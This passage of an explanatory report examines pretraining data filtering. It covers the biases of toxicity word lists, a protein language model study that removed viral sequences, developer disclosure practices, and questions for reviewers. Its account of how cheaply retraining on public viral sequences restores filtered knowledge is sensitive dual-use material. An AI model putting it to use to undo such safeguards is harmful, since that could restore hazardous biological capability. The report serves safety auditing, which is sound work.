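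Despite those ratios, filtering would only slightly reduce women's overall share of mentions, from 21.5% to about 21.2% with the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five. The effect on particular subjects was larger. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, though that is not one of the most common occupations for women in the sample. A developer might want that result, so a reviewer needs to know which mentions the filter removed as well as how many.

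The word lists also removed text for poor reasons. "Married to" and "slave" were two of the five most common matches on the HateBase list, and "slave" would match a lot of writing about history. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

The last two rows show quality filters, which developers sometimes expect to also remove harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the harmful text than either filter did.

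Counting names with Wikidata misses most people on the web, who have no entry, and Wikidata contains more men than women and more Westerners than other people. A developer could still check a CBRN filter this way by counting mentions of diseases and countries. The documents that O'Brien's filter removed include an article about Ebola in West Africa, and its blocklist includes the name of a mosquito that carries dengue. Such a filter could plausibly deprive a model of more information about health in Guinea than in Norway, but the team broke down the removed text by source, so we can't tell whether this one did. Counting political topics in the same way would help an auditor detect the hidden censorship that Ball and Hackemann worry about.

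### A filter with a clear definition

All these checks are harder because people disagree about which texts are hazardous. A study of proteins shows what happens when people mostly agree. Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters, and researchers use these models to predict how mutations change a protein.

In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere released *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tested the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data. As with Evo 2, the researchers could use each sequence's organism label to decide what to remove.

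| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team still had to make a few decisions by hand. To mark the pathogens on official control lists, it added nine entries and removed one false match. It also added three hantaviruses that make people ill, because the database didn't list humans as a host for them.

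The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 15% lower. On other proteins, the loss changed by less than 0.01 with every filter they tried. The narrowest filter removed 1/42 as much data as the widest but had about 63% of its effect.

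Removing viruses from the training data had a larger effect on predictions about viral proteins in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact figures could change if the work were repeated.

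The filter affected some viruses much more than others. In the largest model trained without viruses, one family, the retroviruses (which include HIV), accounted for about 77.5% of the extra loss. Accuracy at predicting mutations, measured by a rank correlation where 1 is perfect, also fell most unevenly, by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes flu. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so performance could fall further there. A reviewer who saw only the average fall of 0.124 might overestimate how much the filter had reduced accuracy for flu.

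The filter was much less successful at keeping the knowledge out. The researchers trained the filtered models further on the removed viral sequences, and performance on the two main tests returned to about the unfiltered level. Restoring the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, so the price could become a real obstacle for models much larger than those tested.

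The cost of computing may not protect text filters much better than protein filters. The protein team estimates that one run of O'Brien's longest retraining attack would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would spend more on data, since even WMDP's proxy datasets were expensive to make and truly dangerous documents would be harder to assemble. Data is less of an obstacle for viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public and an attacker could use the researchers' removal labels to choose which ones to retrain on.

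A clear definition therefore lets the developer know exactly what the filter removed and test the model one virus family at a time, with almost no loss of performance elsewhere. The definition doesn't settle how wide the category should be, and the team had to try four versions. It also doesn't measure danger. The researchers tested how well models predict viral proteins, and they say no benchmark yet connects such scores to the risk of harm.

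Text about viruses is probably harder to filter cleanly than protein sequences, because a sequence belongs to one organism, while a web page can mix a dangerous method with a hospital's advice to patients. If text filtering does work less well, vague definitions are probably part of the reason. But the protein result means that even a perfect definition would not by itself make a text filter hard to undo.

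### What developers disclose

An outside reviewer can run few of these checks without the developer's help. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues criticised developers including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for mentioning filtering without giving precise details.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found the same vagueness, mostly about filters for toxic text, in a survey of 55 technical reports on English language models. The earliest reports did not address harmful content. After researchers criticised this in 2021, some developers published their filters and even unfiltered versions of their data. Developers have tended to disclose less in more recent reports.

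| Model and report | What the developer disclosed about removing harmful text |
|---|---|
| O'Brien's research models (2025) | Method, code, amounts removed, samples and test results |
| Google's Gemma (2024) | Rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content" |
| Google's Gemini (2023) | Safety filtering "based on our policies" |
| Alibaba's Qwen (2023) | Use of a toxicity classifier |
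| Claude (2023), DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mistral's Mixtral (2024) | No filtering strategy mentioned |

Some developers have published more about their filtering experiments than about how they filtered the data for their products. Anthropic's account of its CBRN filtering experiment is valuable, but customers cannot learn from it what Anthropic removed from the training data for any particular Claude model.

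There is little evidence that this has changed since 2025. The protein study describes filtering as common in production models, citing reports on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Dolma, an openly documented corpus. As evidence that filtering text works, it cites three research experiments but no developer's account of a commercial model. This is only a hint, because the study did not survey model cards, the documents developers publish with their models. Developers have released many models since O'Brien's team wrote, so the 2025 finding is no substitute for reading a particular 2026 model's card.

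Secrecy is justified for some of this information. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the full set of removed documents as a precaution, and a developer filtering truly hazardous text would have stronger reasons to withhold its own. But they also published their removal rates, test scores, a sample of their blocklist terms and a few harmless-looking examples. A developer could release similar figures without showing attackers which documents to look for, and let an auditor see the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

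### Questions for a reviewer

- Do the answers below describe the released model, or an experiment on a smaller one?
- What written rule did the labellers follow, and how often did two of them disagree?
- What share of the documents and of the tokens did the filter remove, in each language and from each source?
- How many removed documents did people read, and how many were false alarms?
- How many kept documents did people read, and how many hazardous ones could remain given that number?
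- Who wrote the test questions, and had they seen the documents used to build the filter?
- What does a model score on the test when it sees only the answer options?
- Does the result hold when the developer scores the answers' text instead of their letters?
- Did an unfiltered model with otherwise identical training take the same tests?
- How did the filtered model do on the legitimate subjects closest to the target, and how small a loss could those tests have detected?
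- Which diseases, countries, languages or groups of people lost more than their share of text?
- How much data and money did it take to restore the knowledge, and can anyone download that data?
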